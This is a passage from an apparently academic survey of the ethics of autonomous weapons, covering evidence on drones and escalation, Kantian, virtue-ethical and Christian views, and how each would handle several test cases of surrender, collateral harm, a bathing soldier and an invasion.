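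The available evidence concerns remotely piloted drones and mostly measures opinions. In experiments in the dissertation *Prone to Drone*, people saw drones as less risky than ground troops, which raised their support for military action. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that such results were misleading, since leaders may choose drones for conflicts that would be especially dangerous for ground troops. In three survey experiments, they led people to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and troops, and support was then the same for both. Opinions are also an imperfect guide to whether a war will happen, since a government may start a war that the public opposes or avoid one that the public supports.

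Drones may also calm a crisis. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, gave teams of people with military experience a fictional crisis in which an enemy shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes in response, while all three teams that lost a plane with its four crew members did. With seven games and 28 players, the study is too small to show how often this would happen, but events in 2015 followed the same pattern. When Turkey destroyed a Russian drone that October, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Russia responded to the loss of a crewed jet with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels.

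Autonomy might remove some of this restraint. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to talk, but opposing machines could exchange fire in seconds, a danger that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses under the name "flash wars". After a wargame study for the research organisation RAND, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* that the speed of machine decisions could lead to unintended escalation. Like Lin-Greenberg's games, the RAND study can show that an outcome is plausible but not how likely it is.

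Cold War false alarms show why time to think matters. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, and people had to assess each one. A machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking each alarm for a real attack would have had about an 11% chance of responding to at least one of them. Nobody proposes having an ordinary autonomous weapon assess such alarms, but small error rates also matter for machines that make thousands of decisions a day.

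The evidence for an arms race is mixed. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that wars such as the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes war between great powers more likely. In Ukraine, massed attacks by armoured vehicles now suffer ruinous losses to cheap drones, and weapons that favour defenders tend to discourage invasions. Much of the spending may be ordinary modernisation that would have happened anyway.

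The number of armed groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, according to Vision of Humanity's *How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict*, though drone strikes caused just under 2% of battle deaths in 2023. Kempkey and colleagues report that cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. So far, armed groups have mostly acquired cheap hardware and the skill to fly it. If software that selects targets spreads the same way, groups with few trained pilots could launch many more attacks, and a consequentialist would have to count the resulting deaths against the states that developed the software.

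## Kantian ethics and human dignity

Kantian ethics, which comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), is the best-known form of deontology, a family of theories on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do. For consequentialists, by contrast, a large enough benefit can justify any killing. Kant called his basic principle the categorical imperative, a command that binds people whatever they want. He worded it in several ways, and the debate about autonomous weapons draws on two of them.

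Under Kant's formula of universal law, people should act only on maxims they could want everyone to follow. A maxim is the rule behind an act, covering what a person will do, in what circumstances and for what purpose. In *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Ozlem Ulgen (2017) gives Kant's example of a promise the speaker means to break. If everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them, so making one would be pointless.

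Kant's formula of humanity requires people to treat human beings, themselves included, never merely as a means but always also as an end. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means of getting home, but not merely as a means, because the driver agreed to the job and can leave it. A kidnapper treats his hostage merely as a means because he gives the hostage no say. Kant thought human beings are ends because they can reason and hold themselves to moral rules, and he called this status dignity, a worth that nothing else can replace.

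### A consistency test for maxims

The formula of universal law seems suited to a computer because it can be applied by checking for contradictions, without a list of good and bad acts. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Thomas Powers (2005) describes how a machine might use it. The machine checks whether the maxim behind a proposed act would be consistent if everyone followed it. If not, the act is forbidden. If leaving the act undone would be forbidden, the act is obligatory. Any other act is permissible.

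Suppose a commander's maxim is to fake surrenders so that his men can get close enough to shoot. If every army did this, nobody would accept a surrender and the trick would stop working, so the maxim fails Kant's universal law test. A maxim of shooting anyone who surrenders, in case it is a trick, passes the test even though acting on it is a war crime. If every army did this, soldiers would stop surrendering, but the shooters would still be safe from tricks, so there is no contradiction.

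Kant also tested maxims like this one by asking whether a rational person could want to live in a world where everyone followed them. Most soldiers couldn't want a world without mercy for those who surrender, because any of them might need to surrender one day. A robot never needs mercy, so its programmers would have to answer the question as human beings and program the robot with their answer.

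Powers warned that Kant's test might be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves, and he considered adding further maxims and "buttressing" rules. Even the fake surrender example needs such an addition, because programmers must tell the machine that armies stop accepting surrenders once they have been tricked often enough. But the more such rules the programmers supply, the more the verdicts depend on those rules and the less on Kant's formula.

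A later article, *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006), compares three versions of the test. The simplest deduces what to do directly from the facts. The second uses commonsense reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, a machine might conclude that a man with raised hands is surrendering, then withdraw that conclusion when it detects a grenade in one hand. The third treats moral deliberation like revising a set of beliefs to keep them coherent. The second and third suit a battlefield better than simple deduction, but someone still has to decide which conclusion to drop when two conflict.

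A programmer can also defeat the test by making the maxim very specific. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving ambulance. Using the siren to save time on routine trips fails the test, because if every ambulance did it, other drivers would ignore sirens. But if the programmer writes a separate instruction for each route and each hour of the day, each instruction passes, because it applies too rarely for other drivers to notice. A weapon's programmer could do the same by writing a rule that covers only men surrendering at one crossroads on one afternoon.

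Their remedy is to test the true reason for the act, stated in full generality, which works if someone knows that reason. Hooker and Kim point out that many AI systems choose actions with neural networks, so the machine's rule may be only to do whatever a network with a certain design and training indicates, which leaves very little to test.

### Whether anyone may build a Kantian machine

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that a Kantian is not permitted to build a Kantian moral machine, a problem that better logic would not solve. Jeffrey White reconstructs and answers this argument in *Autonomous Reboot*.

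Tonkens starts from Kant's view that a moral agent must have reason and freedom. A free agent gives itself the moral law and could also break it. But the engineers who work on moral machines want robots that always behave ethically. Such a robot would do what its rules determined, so it would have no free will. Tonkens's example is a military robot that could not withhold fire when given sound orders to shoot. He argues that a robot like this can act as a Kantian would but isn't a moral agent.

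If the engineers built a free machine instead, it would sometimes be able to do wrong, which is what they were trying to prevent. It would also be a rational being with dignity, and making it to serve other people's purposes would treat it merely as a means, which Kant's formula of humanity forbids. To treat it as an end, people would have to give it rights and a standing like their own. Tonkens thinks people should refuse machines such rights by default, and that anyone who disagrees has to give reasons.

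White accepts much of this. He agrees that a Kantian machine would have to be able to act immorally, and he calls Arkin's "moral governor" a contradiction in terms, because an agent under a governor doesn't govern itself. But he takes up the challenge to give reasons, arguing that people must grant rights to machines of the right kind and that Kantian ethics requires us to create such machines. He compares engineers to parents, who are responsible for how they raise their children and for what the children do. The comparison helps answer the charge that engineers would be using the machine merely as a means. Parents may have a child partly in the hope of help on the farm, and they do no wrong as long as the child can grow up to choose another life.

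White's reply does not help the case for autonomous weapons, though. A robot with rights could also choose another life, and an army that sent it into battle without its consent would be conscripting it. The army could no longer treat it as expendable, and much of Arkin's case for robots depends on their having no life to protect. White himself says nothing could be further from Kantian ethics than mechanical slaughter.

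Hooker and Kim's theory challenges Tonkens's idea of freedom. They say behaviour counts as autonomous action if it can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only physical causes, but a man who holds his breath to cure his hiccups also has a reason, even though his brain is just as physical. So a machine could be autonomous even if a program determines what it does.

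They add that reasons explain an action only if they are coherent, and that ethical principles are simply conditions for coherence. On this view, a truly autonomous machine cannot act unethically, because if it seems to, its reasons were incoherent and it wasn't really acting. This removes the conflict Tonkens saw between a free machine and a reliably ethical one.

Hooker and Kim's claim that an autonomous machine would act ethically is true largely by definition. If a robot shot prisoners, they could say that it had failed to act autonomously, but that would not protect the prisoners. They don't claim that anyone can or should build machines that are autonomous in their sense. Until someone does, they would apply the ethical principles to the human designer. For today's weapons, the question is therefore what a designer may build for use against other people.

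### Whether killing by machine violates dignity

Many opponents of autonomous weapons think that letting a machine kill a person wrongs him, even if he is a lawful target and dies no more painfully than he would from a soldier's bullet. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems: a threat to human dignity?* (2018) quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who say that letting a programmed machine "decide" to kill abandons the whole idea of dignity. Popes have also appealed to dignity, on religious grounds. It is difficult to explain why being killed by a machine is a further wrong, beyond any wrong in being killed in war.

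Ulgen's explanation relies on Kant's distinction between relative and objective ends. A relative end is something people happen to want, and something of equal value can replace it. A human being is an objective end, which nothing can replace. An army that sends an autonomous weapon to kill someone in the hope of preventing harm gives up an objective end for a relative one. Ulgen makes the same complaint about the legal rule on proportionality, which in her view treats the dead as quantities.

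That argument would also condemn a soldier who shoots an enemy in the hope of preventing harm, yet Ulgen allows war and self-defence as exceptions to the duty not to harm others. Two further objections apply more closely to machines. The first is that an army that replaces its soldiers with machines protects its own people's dignity and ranks it above that of the people it targets, but this applies equally to remotely piloted drones. The second is that a robot lacks a human being's discretion to pull back at the last moment or find another way, and only this objection concerns autonomy in particular.

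In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow (2016) builds a more careful argument on Nagel's work. Nagel held that whatever we do to another person on purpose, even in war, we must aim at him as a person, in a way he could recognise. Sparrow uses this to explain why distinction matters. A soldier who asks whether the figure ahead is a civilian admits that the figure may have a right not to be attacked, and so treats him as a fellow human being. That relationship seems to be missing when an autonomous weapon attacks, since in a sense nobody has decided that this man should die.

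Sparrow himself raises the main difficulty with this argument. It works best if the robot is the killer, but a robot without moral agency looks more like a tool. If it is a tool, the relationship that matters is between the target and the officer who launched the weapon. The officer doesn't know whom it will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, so its victim isn't yet determined when a soldier lays it. If respect for the enemy is possible with those weapons, it should be possible with an autonomous one.

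He doesn't think the comparison clears autonomous weapons completely. It could just as well make people more uneasy about mines. And the more a weapon's defenders praise its ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to see the weapon as merely carrying out the officer's intention, which makes it harder to hold the officer responsible.

Sparrow's final argument relies on convention, because whether an act shows respect depends partly on what people take the act to mean. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and he takes this as evidence that most people see such killing as treating human beings "like vermin". He concludes that states should ban the weapons, though he concedes that the theory behind a ban is weaker than many campaigners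 suppose.

If killing with autonomous weapons is an insult only by convention, the insult might disappear once people got used to these weapons, as they have to artillery. Sparrow answers that people once accepted chemical weapons too, and now think they were always wrong. That is a reason to establish a convention against autonomous weapons soon, while most people still dislike the idea of them, but it doesn't show that the dislike is correct.

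Sparrow also answers Arkin's claim that robots need only do better than soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Civilians might say they would prefer robots, but that wouldn't settle the matter either, because they would be choosing between two threats from the same army, and Sparrow says consent given under those conditions is coerced.

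### Whether the objection singles out these weapons

Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, argues that supporters of a ban on grounds of dignity need a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always offends dignity. He says they have not agreed on one. The candidates tend to fail because other weapons share them or because some autonomous weapons might lack them. Mines and missiles, for example, also kill anonymous victims from a distance. Mistaking civilians for fighters does offend dignity, but a better autonomous weapon might not do it.

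Amanda Sharkey (2018) reaches a similar view from the other side of the debate. She thinks autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways but that other weapons do too, so opponents shouldn't rely on dignity alone. Lim (2019) rejects the idea that a human killer's capacity for emotion makes the moral difference. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) points out that the violations would often be invisible. If a missile destroys a building, the wreckage doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target. This makes a ban harder to enforce, though a violation that is hard to detect can still be wrong.

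Kahn imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only soldiers available will probably attack civilians, while advanced autonomous weapons would almost never do so. Kahn thinks the officer is allowed to use the weapons, and must use them if taking the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of other civilians.

Kahn grants for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons would show contempt for enemy fighters, treating them like rats to be cleared from a derelict building. But he distinguishes two levels of dignity. Violations of basic dignity, such as torture and enslavement, damage a person's ability to direct his own life. Lesser violations insult people without doing that damage. Kahn counts carelessness with civilians' lives as a basic violation and contempt for combatants as a lesser one, and he gives basic dignity priority.

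He admits that he asserts this ranking "rather dogmatically", and Ulgen would reject it because it allows an army to wrong some people to protect others. The example also leaves the officer no third option, such as remotely piloted weapons or better soldiers. Still, it is a challenge for anyone who wants an absolute ban, since they would have to tell the civilians at Point Delta that they must face the dangerous soldiers because the robots would have insulted the men defending it.

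### Heller and his critics

Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law, argued that nearly all criticism of autonomous weapons is based on an ideal human soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly and controls his feelings. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists. The Harvard National Security Journal published replies to his argument in 2025, along with his response.

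Two of the critics, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, argue that killing has a moral meaning that only human beings can grasp. They say their side never claimed that soldiers were good. Heller had compared autonomous weapons with older ones, such as the Mark 46 torpedo and the CAPTOR mine, and with "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that those soldiers still know what it is to kill someone, even if they don't know whom. They also think newer systems choose from a far wider range of targets than the torpedo or the mine.

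They report that users of the American targeting system Project Maven may approve as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. They offer this as a warning about where the technology leads. It also complicates the defence of human judgement, because it shows that an army can keep a person in the loop and still lose most of what they value about human decisions.

Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the comparison between soldiers and machines. She says there are no good statistics on how often people choose the wrong target, and that most armies are combining people with AI instead of replacing people with it.

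Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, calls his position "unabashedly consequentialist". He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon only where it can show that the weapon obeys the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. He expects autonomous weapons to meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in crowded cities. If they never meet it, he says he will join the campaign against them. But he asks what moral argument remains for refusing them if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

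Part of this dispute is about evidence. Schwarz and Renic point out that one of Heller's examples of accurate machine vision came from a company's promotional video for a detector meant for shopping malls and hotels. Criticism of that kind will weaken as the technology improves. The rest of their case does not depend on error rates, so data cannot settle it. Heller considers this a defect, because evidence could disprove his prediction but not their principle. But that is generally true of moral principles, including his own principle that fewer deaths are better. His strongest point is that anyone who objects to killing by machine as such has to accept that more civilians may die in some wars because of the objection.

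### What a Kantian rule-follower would do

A machine that followed Kantian rules would need both formulas, since the consistency test alone permits too much. In Case A it would hold its fire. Shooting the man because his comrades faked a surrender last week would sacrifice him for others' safety because of something he may not have done. Unlike a consequentialist, the machine would not base its decision on the odds of a trick. It would still have to recognise the surrender, which Sparrow regards as the main obstacle to using such weapons even in simple settings. Heller thinks this is mostly a matter of detecting raised hands or a white flag.

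In Case B, a Kantian would look at who causes the deaths, which is the machine if it strikes now and the mortar crew if it waits. A Kantian who thinks it worse to kill than to fail to prevent a killing would have the machine wait. One who accepts double effect could allow the strike, because the neighbours' deaths do nothing to stop the shelling, so the strike doesn't use the neighbours as a means.

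Hooker and Kim's principles raise doubts even about the later strike. The principles allow force only if it prevents nothing except unethical behaviour. In their example, a robot that locks its owner in a closet to stop him cheating on his taxes goes too far, because it also stops him doing anything else. Killing a person also prevents everything else they might do, so on a strict reading the machine could never kill the crew, and it begins to resemble the pacifist robot that Tonkens discussed in a later paper.

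The consistency test would permit the killing in Case C, because every army could, without contradiction, follow the maxim of killing enemy soldiers wherever it finds them. The formula of humanity counts against the killing, because the bathing soldier threatens nobody now and his death would achieve very little. Ulgen worries that a machine couldn't hold back here as a person might. A programmer could supply a rule against killing people who pose no immediate threat, but the machine would then be following the rule rather than deciding to spare him.

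The verdict in Case D depends on how someone writes the maxim. "Fire on anyone who attacks our troops" passes the test easily. But the true reason for firing, stated generally, is to help an army keep land it has seized. That maxim fails because if every state seized land whenever it could, no conqueror could count on keeping any. The machine should therefore refuse to fire, even if a quick victory for the invader would save lives. However, an invader could get round this test, or a consequentialist rule, by entering "self-defence" as the reason.

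### What a Kantian would let anyone build

Good behaviour in the four cases wouldn't make the machine acceptable to everyone who uses Kant's ideas. Someone who thinks that killing by machine violates dignity in itself would forbid building it to kill people, even if it would spare the surrendering man every time. Ulgen would allow a machine that tracks and identifies people but doesn't kill them. In Case B it could track the mortar crew and leave the strike to a human operator. That would be only a small disadvantage while the radio link worked, but if the enemy jammed the link, the shelling would continue.

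Sparrow's ban would sacrifice the most in the settings where he thinks autonomous weapons could work best. He accepts that they might identify ships, tanks and aircraft in a defined area more reliably than people do. Those targets usually have crews, so the objection from respect still applies. It does not apply to a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles, because missiles carry no people.

Kahn would let research continue, since he thinks an army might one day have a duty to use such weapons. His conditions are stricter than the law in two of the test cases. He requires each attack to be militarily necessary, which would probably protect the bathing soldier. His standard also covers only actions in a just war, so the invaders in Case D couldn't appeal to it, but once the weapon exists, nothing in its design would stop them from obtaining it.

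## Virtue ethics and the freedom to spare an enemy

Virtue ethics is mainly concerned with character, and Ulgen's worry that a machine could not hold back as a person might is central to it. A virtue ethicist asks less about results or maxims than about what a good person would do in the circumstances. The tradition goes back to Aristotle, who thought people become good much as they learn a craft, by practising until the right responses become habits.

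Armies already use the language of virtue. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) list courage, loyalty, honour and discipline among the traditional military virtues, and say that restraint, compassion and mercy are becoming more prominent. Soldiers also count justice among their virtues, and justice includes giving enemies what they are owed.

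These virtues can conflict, as when loyalty to a dead comrade pulls against mercy for the man who shot him. Each virtue also lies between two opposite faults, as courage does between cowardice and recklessness, and no rule fixes exactly where. Finding the right place takes practical wisdom, the skill of seeing what a situation calls for. A sergeant with orders to stop every vehicle might notice a bleeding child in the back of a speeding car and wave it through. Arkin treats emotion as a cause of abuses, but Aristotelians think well-trained emotions help people notice such things.

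### The Navy study

The US Office of Naval Research paid for *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), an early study of how to build morality into military robots. The study compared "top-down" designs, in which engineers turn a moral theory into software, with "bottom-up" designs, in which a robot learns from experience and feedback. The top-down theories it examined most closely were Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction.

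They found top-down rules inadequate on their own, because rules can conflict and a robot also has to recognise when each one applies. A robot ordered to protect people might see a medic holding a knife over a wounded fighter and mistake the medic for an attacker. Military codes can't cover every situation either, so officers leave much to the soldier's judgment. A utilitarian robot would have a single principle, so it would face no conflicts between rules, but it might run out of time before forecasting the consequences of each option.

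Lin and colleagues also argued that Kantian ethics doesn't suit a military robot, because the robot would choose only the means to goals its commander had set. The same objection seems to apply to virtue ethics, since a soldier shows his character partly by which orders he refuses.

Learning alone also works best with one clear goal, and it would leave a robot in an unfamiliar situation with no rules to fall back on. They therefore preferred a hybrid, in which the robot starts with some fixed rules and develops a character through training. Virtue ethics appealed to them because it allows for a robot that is fierce towards enemies and gentle towards comrades, and because virtues depend on a person's role, as good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman. They denied that lacking a conscience is a true virtue in a hitman, even though it may make him better at his work, because a true virtue must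 also contribute to human flourishing.

Their more modest practical advice was that engineers should give the robot a "virtuous partial character" and commanders should send it only into situations that this character can handle. For now, the character would consist largely of obeying the laws of war and the rules of engagement. That is close to Arkin's rulebook, and it leaves out the practical wisdom that makes virtue ethics attractive.

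### Whether a machine could be virtuous

The philosopher Don Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* proposes keeping rules like Arkin's and adding neural networks that learn habits of moral response, much as children do. A network trained on many examples of soldiers holding their fire might hold fire in a situation no programmer had foreseen. Lin and colleagues thought the networks of 2008 were far from this kind of learning, but networks have improved greatly since.

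Wood and Rebera doubt that machines can acquire such judgment. They argue that nobody can reduce it to rules, and that if anyone could, engineers would probably have programmed machines with them already. This isn't a convincing argument against Howard, because a neural network can learn a skill that nobody knows how to write down. Their point about opacity is harder to answer. Nobody can see exactly which features of a scene a large network has relied on, so a weapon that seems to have learned to spare bathing soldiers may only have learned to ignore people near water.

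Arkin similarly objects that operators could not reliably predict such a robot or get a proper justification from it. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that they often invent their reasons afterwards. But a soldier's bad habits are mostly limited to him, while an army might install the same faulty network in thousands of weapons.

Somebody also has to decide which morality the network should learn. For weapons, Howard relies on the broad international agreement on the laws of war. That agreement does not help with the bathing soldier, because the law does not require anyone to spare him.

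Even a well-trained machine might only imitate virtue. Aristotle's virtuous person does the right thing for the right reasons and with the right feelings. A robot that advances under fire isn't brave in this sense, because it has no fear to overcome. Calling a robot merciful is also odd if it never wanted to kill anyone. Restraint and justice are easier to attribute to a machine, since they depend more on outward conduct.

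The difference between a soldier's mercy and a machine's programmed restraint could matter in a crisis, even if the man who is spared may not care about it, because a person's character can be a check on his orders. A soldier ordered to burn a village may refuse in disgust. A robot has no character that could make it refuse, so someone who gained control of its software could simply remove its restraint.

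### Virtue in the operator

Wood and Rebera look for virtue in the person who uses the machine. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who can't know what the animal is thinking but learns to read the signs that it is nearing its limits. They think that, by default, commanders should not use an opaque system.

The exception depends on their idea that fatigue and stress use up a limited supply of judgment. In their example, a commander can cope with the enemy forces massing against her but expects to make serious mistakes if the enemy also opens a second front. If that happens and she has no better option, she could hand over a narrow task, such as shooting down incoming missiles and drones, and save her judgment for other decisions. Her superiors should take the choice away if she lacks the honesty or courage to recognise her limits.

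They add that a commander who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost no capacity for judgment left, or else she delegated too much. This standard seems dangerous because it leaves her almost nothing in reserve for a surprise attack that evening.

A wise operator also can't guarantee mercy. She may choose the time and place of a launch carefully, but if the weapon then searches by itself, she won't see the man it finds bathing an hour later.

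### The soldier who doesn't shoot

Case C resembles stories in Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* about soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and chose not to fire. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, quote one that Walzer took from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. A half-dressed man jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot, but he held his fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature".

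Walzer doesn't think shooting such a man would break the rules of war. But he thinks these refusals reflect something central to those rules, because recognising someone's right to life means recognising a fellow creature as valuable as oneself.

A virtue ethicist would normally want the bathing soldier spared. A soldier who killed him for so little gain would seem callous or too fond of killing. But if the bather commanded a gun crew and was due back in ten minutes to shell a town, concern for the people there would count in favour of shooting him, unless someone could capture him first. Virtue ethics has no formula for this, and two decent soldiers might disagree.

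Orwell's story also makes mercy look arbitrary, since he might have shot the man if the man had not been holding up his trousers. One answer is that the trousers only helped Orwell notice that the man was a fellow human being, which is true of every enemy soldier. But if that is a reason to spare this man, it is also some reason to spare all the others, and no army could fight if its soldiers always acted on it. A soldier needs practical wisdom to judge when the reason is strong enough to act on.

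### Permission to kill without a duty to kill

The law professors Shany and Shereshevsky build an argument against autonomous weapons on these stories. They assume that the weapons could obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. Their objection is that the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to. On Oxford's AI ethics blog, they describe the harm the law allows as a ceiling and the harm armies actually do as a floor. The gap between the two exists partly because people sometimes choose not to use force, whether from compassion, for political reasons or for no apparent reason. A machine instructed to attack every lawful target it found would close that gap and kill the bathing soldier.

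Shany and Shereshevsky also argue from dignity. While a person controls the weapon, both he and his target can believe that the outcome is still open. Leveringhaus similarly objects that a robot lacks the human ability to choose not to shoot. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller replies that anyone who argues from compassion must also count the soldiers who show none and deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that their argument rests on choice and doesn't need soldiers to be kind. But the freedom to spare an enemy also allows a soldier to murder a prisoner. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their objection could lose its force if the machines greatly reduced suffering.

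In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) base a different argument on administrative law, the law that governs how officials use their powers. When a state exercises power over individuals, its officials must consider each case and may not bind themselves in advance. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a presentation to a UN meeting, Lieblich (2016) said that attackers owe civilians this consideration up to the last moment, so a programmer's earlier judgment can't replace it.

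Lieblich suggested that they might owe it to enemy soldiers too, since the usual moral justification for killing soldiers is that they are a threat. Shany and Shereshevsky want someone to be free to spare the bather. Lieblich's argument would go further and require someone to consider whether he needs to die.

### Whether restraint can be programmed

One reply is that programmers can make a machine hold back. Commanders could use a governor like Arkin's to ban attacks on unarmed soldiers far from the fighting. A machine with that rule would spare every bathing soldier it recognised, which human soldiers do less reliably. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that such machines would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build them.

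A written rule would still miss cases. Orwell's man was running along an enemy trench, probably carrying a message, so a ban on attacking soldiers far from the fighting wouldn't have protected him. Enemy soldiers could also exploit the rule by moving around unarmed and collecting their weapons at the front.

The number of targets also matters. Suppose soldiers come across 100 men like the bather and spare 20 of them, while machines with better sensors find 500 and spare 400. The machines spare a much larger share, but they kill 100 men and the soldiers kill 80.

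Shany and Shereshevsky also suggest that programmed restraint might not satisfy the argument from dignity, because the software would still determine the outcome in advance. But suppose a programmer made the weapon spare one lawful target in twenty at random. The outcome would be open until the last moment, and the target would have some reason to hope, but nobody would call this mercy. So an open outcome can't be enough, and if the argument from dignity works, it must be because a person makes the choice.

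A virtue ethicist also cares about why someone spares an enemy. A soldier who does so on a whim hasn't shown much virtue. A commander who bans the killing of defenceless soldiers has shown more, although she has been merciful to a class of people and knows nothing about the individuals her order will spare.

An army could also leave the final decision to a person. Shany and Shereshevsky think their objections generally don't apply to software that only recommends targets, because the operator can still refuse. Howard points out that drone operators often watch a target for many minutes or even hours, which gives them time to see him as a person. An operator with only the 45 seconds per target that Schwarz and Renic warn about would be free to spare the bather but might not notice that he was bathing.

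### The other three cases

In Case A, a virtuous soldier would hold his fire. It would be unjust to punish the man for his comrades' trick. The soldier would need courage to accept the risk that the man is faking too, whereas a robot could hold its fire without courage.

Virtue ethics gives no single answer in Case B. A good commander would first look for another way, such as warning the neighbours or using a smaller weapon. If there were none, she could reasonably decide either to strike or to wait, and she would regret the deaths either way. A machine could copy her decision but probably not the regret that might make her more careful next time.

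Case D depends on whether the machine has the virtues of a good soldier or those of a good person. Loyalty and discipline would lead it to protect the invading army, but justice would lead it to refuse, as a human soldier might on grounds of conscience, which is also important in Catholic teaching. The invaders would probably prefer a robot that served them bravely and loyally, but by Lin and colleagues' test that robot would be like the hitman, good at its job but without true virtue.

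## Christian ethics

Christians have disagreed for most of their history about whether a follower of Christ may kill in war, so a machine built on Christian ethics could behave in several ways. One that followed the Sermon on the Mount as Mennonites and Quakers read it would never fire on anyone. One that followed Augustine and Thomas Aquinas would fight for a legitimate ruler in a just cause. One built on divine command theory, the view that acts are right or wrong because God commands or forbids them, would do whatever its programmers had entered as God's commands. The Catholic Church now objects to any machine that decides to kill, whatever principles it follows.

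### The pacifist machine

In the Sermon on the Mount, Jesus tells his followers not to resist an evildoer, to turn the other cheek and to love their enemies. The historic peace churches, which include the Mennonites, the Quakers and the Church of the Brethren, think this rules out fighting in any war. In 1661, Quakers told Charles II that they rejected fighting with weapons "for any end, or under any pretence whatsoever".

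This rule would be easy to program, because the machine would never need to tell a soldier from a civilian. It would not fire on the surrendering man in Case A, the mortar crew in Case B, the bather in Case C or the defenders in Case D. In Case B it could still warn the town, carry the wounded to safety or, on a less strict view, shoot down the shells, since that would hurt nobody.

Case B shows why most Christians have not been pacifists. A person who turns the other cheek takes the second blow himself, but here the people in the town would take it instead of the machine. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made a similar objection in *Why the Christian Church Is Not Pacifist* (1940). He respected pacifists who gave up politics as a witness to their faith, but thought that those who proposed non-violence as a policy underestimated human sin and would end up submitting to tyrants.

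It is also doubtful that the Sermon on the Mount applies to machines. The early Anabaptists, from whom the Mennonites descend, wrote in the Schleitheim Confession of 1527 that God had ordained the sword for rulers, but "outside the perfection of Christ". On that view, the Sermon binds Christians, not governments or their weapons. A Mennonite engineer would have to refuse to build an autonomous weapon, even one programmed to follow the Sermon.

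### The just-war machine

Augustine (354–430), a bishop in Roman North Africa, thought the Sermon on the Mount concerned a person's inner disposition more than his outward acts. A soldier could therefore kill without sin if he served a proper authority and did not act from hatred. Augustine thought the real evils of war were things like cruelty, vengefulness and the lust for power.

Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, set three conditions for a just war. Only a ruler with legitimate authority may wage it, because a private person can take his quarrel to a court. The war must have a just cause, meaning that the people under attack have done some wrong that deserves it. Those who fight must also have a right intention, to promote good or prevent evil, and Aquinas adds that a wicked intention can make a war wrong even if it meets the other two conditions.

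Someone has to judge whether the authority is legitimate and the cause is just before switching the machine on. Software could check that an order carried the right digital signature, but that would prove only which headquarters had sent it, and the signature would be the same after a coup.

Right intention is harder to apply. It may be required only of the people who use the weapon, as it is with a sword. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon to defend a town has no particular intention towards the man it finds an hour later.

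Engineers could look for a machine's intention in its plan. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) translates the doctrine, which goes back to Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, into a logic with operators for what an agent believes, intends and ought to do. A computer can then check whether the harm is a means to the good by tracing which steps of the plan cause which results.

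The point at which a machine stops attacking also shows its intention. Suppose one machine's goal in Case B is to end the shelling and another's is to kill enemy soldiers. Both would attack the mortar crew, but if the crew abandoned the mortar and ran, only the second would chase them. An army could test a machine for this behavior more easily than it could discover a soldier's intentions.

Augustine also thought a soldier should keep some goodwill towards the enemy even while fighting him. Arkin emphasises that a machine has no hatred, but it has no goodwill either. The absence of hatred may be enough if right intention is meant to prevent cruelty. But if it is meant to protect the soul of the person who kills, the condition applies to whoever sent the machine, because the machine has no soul.

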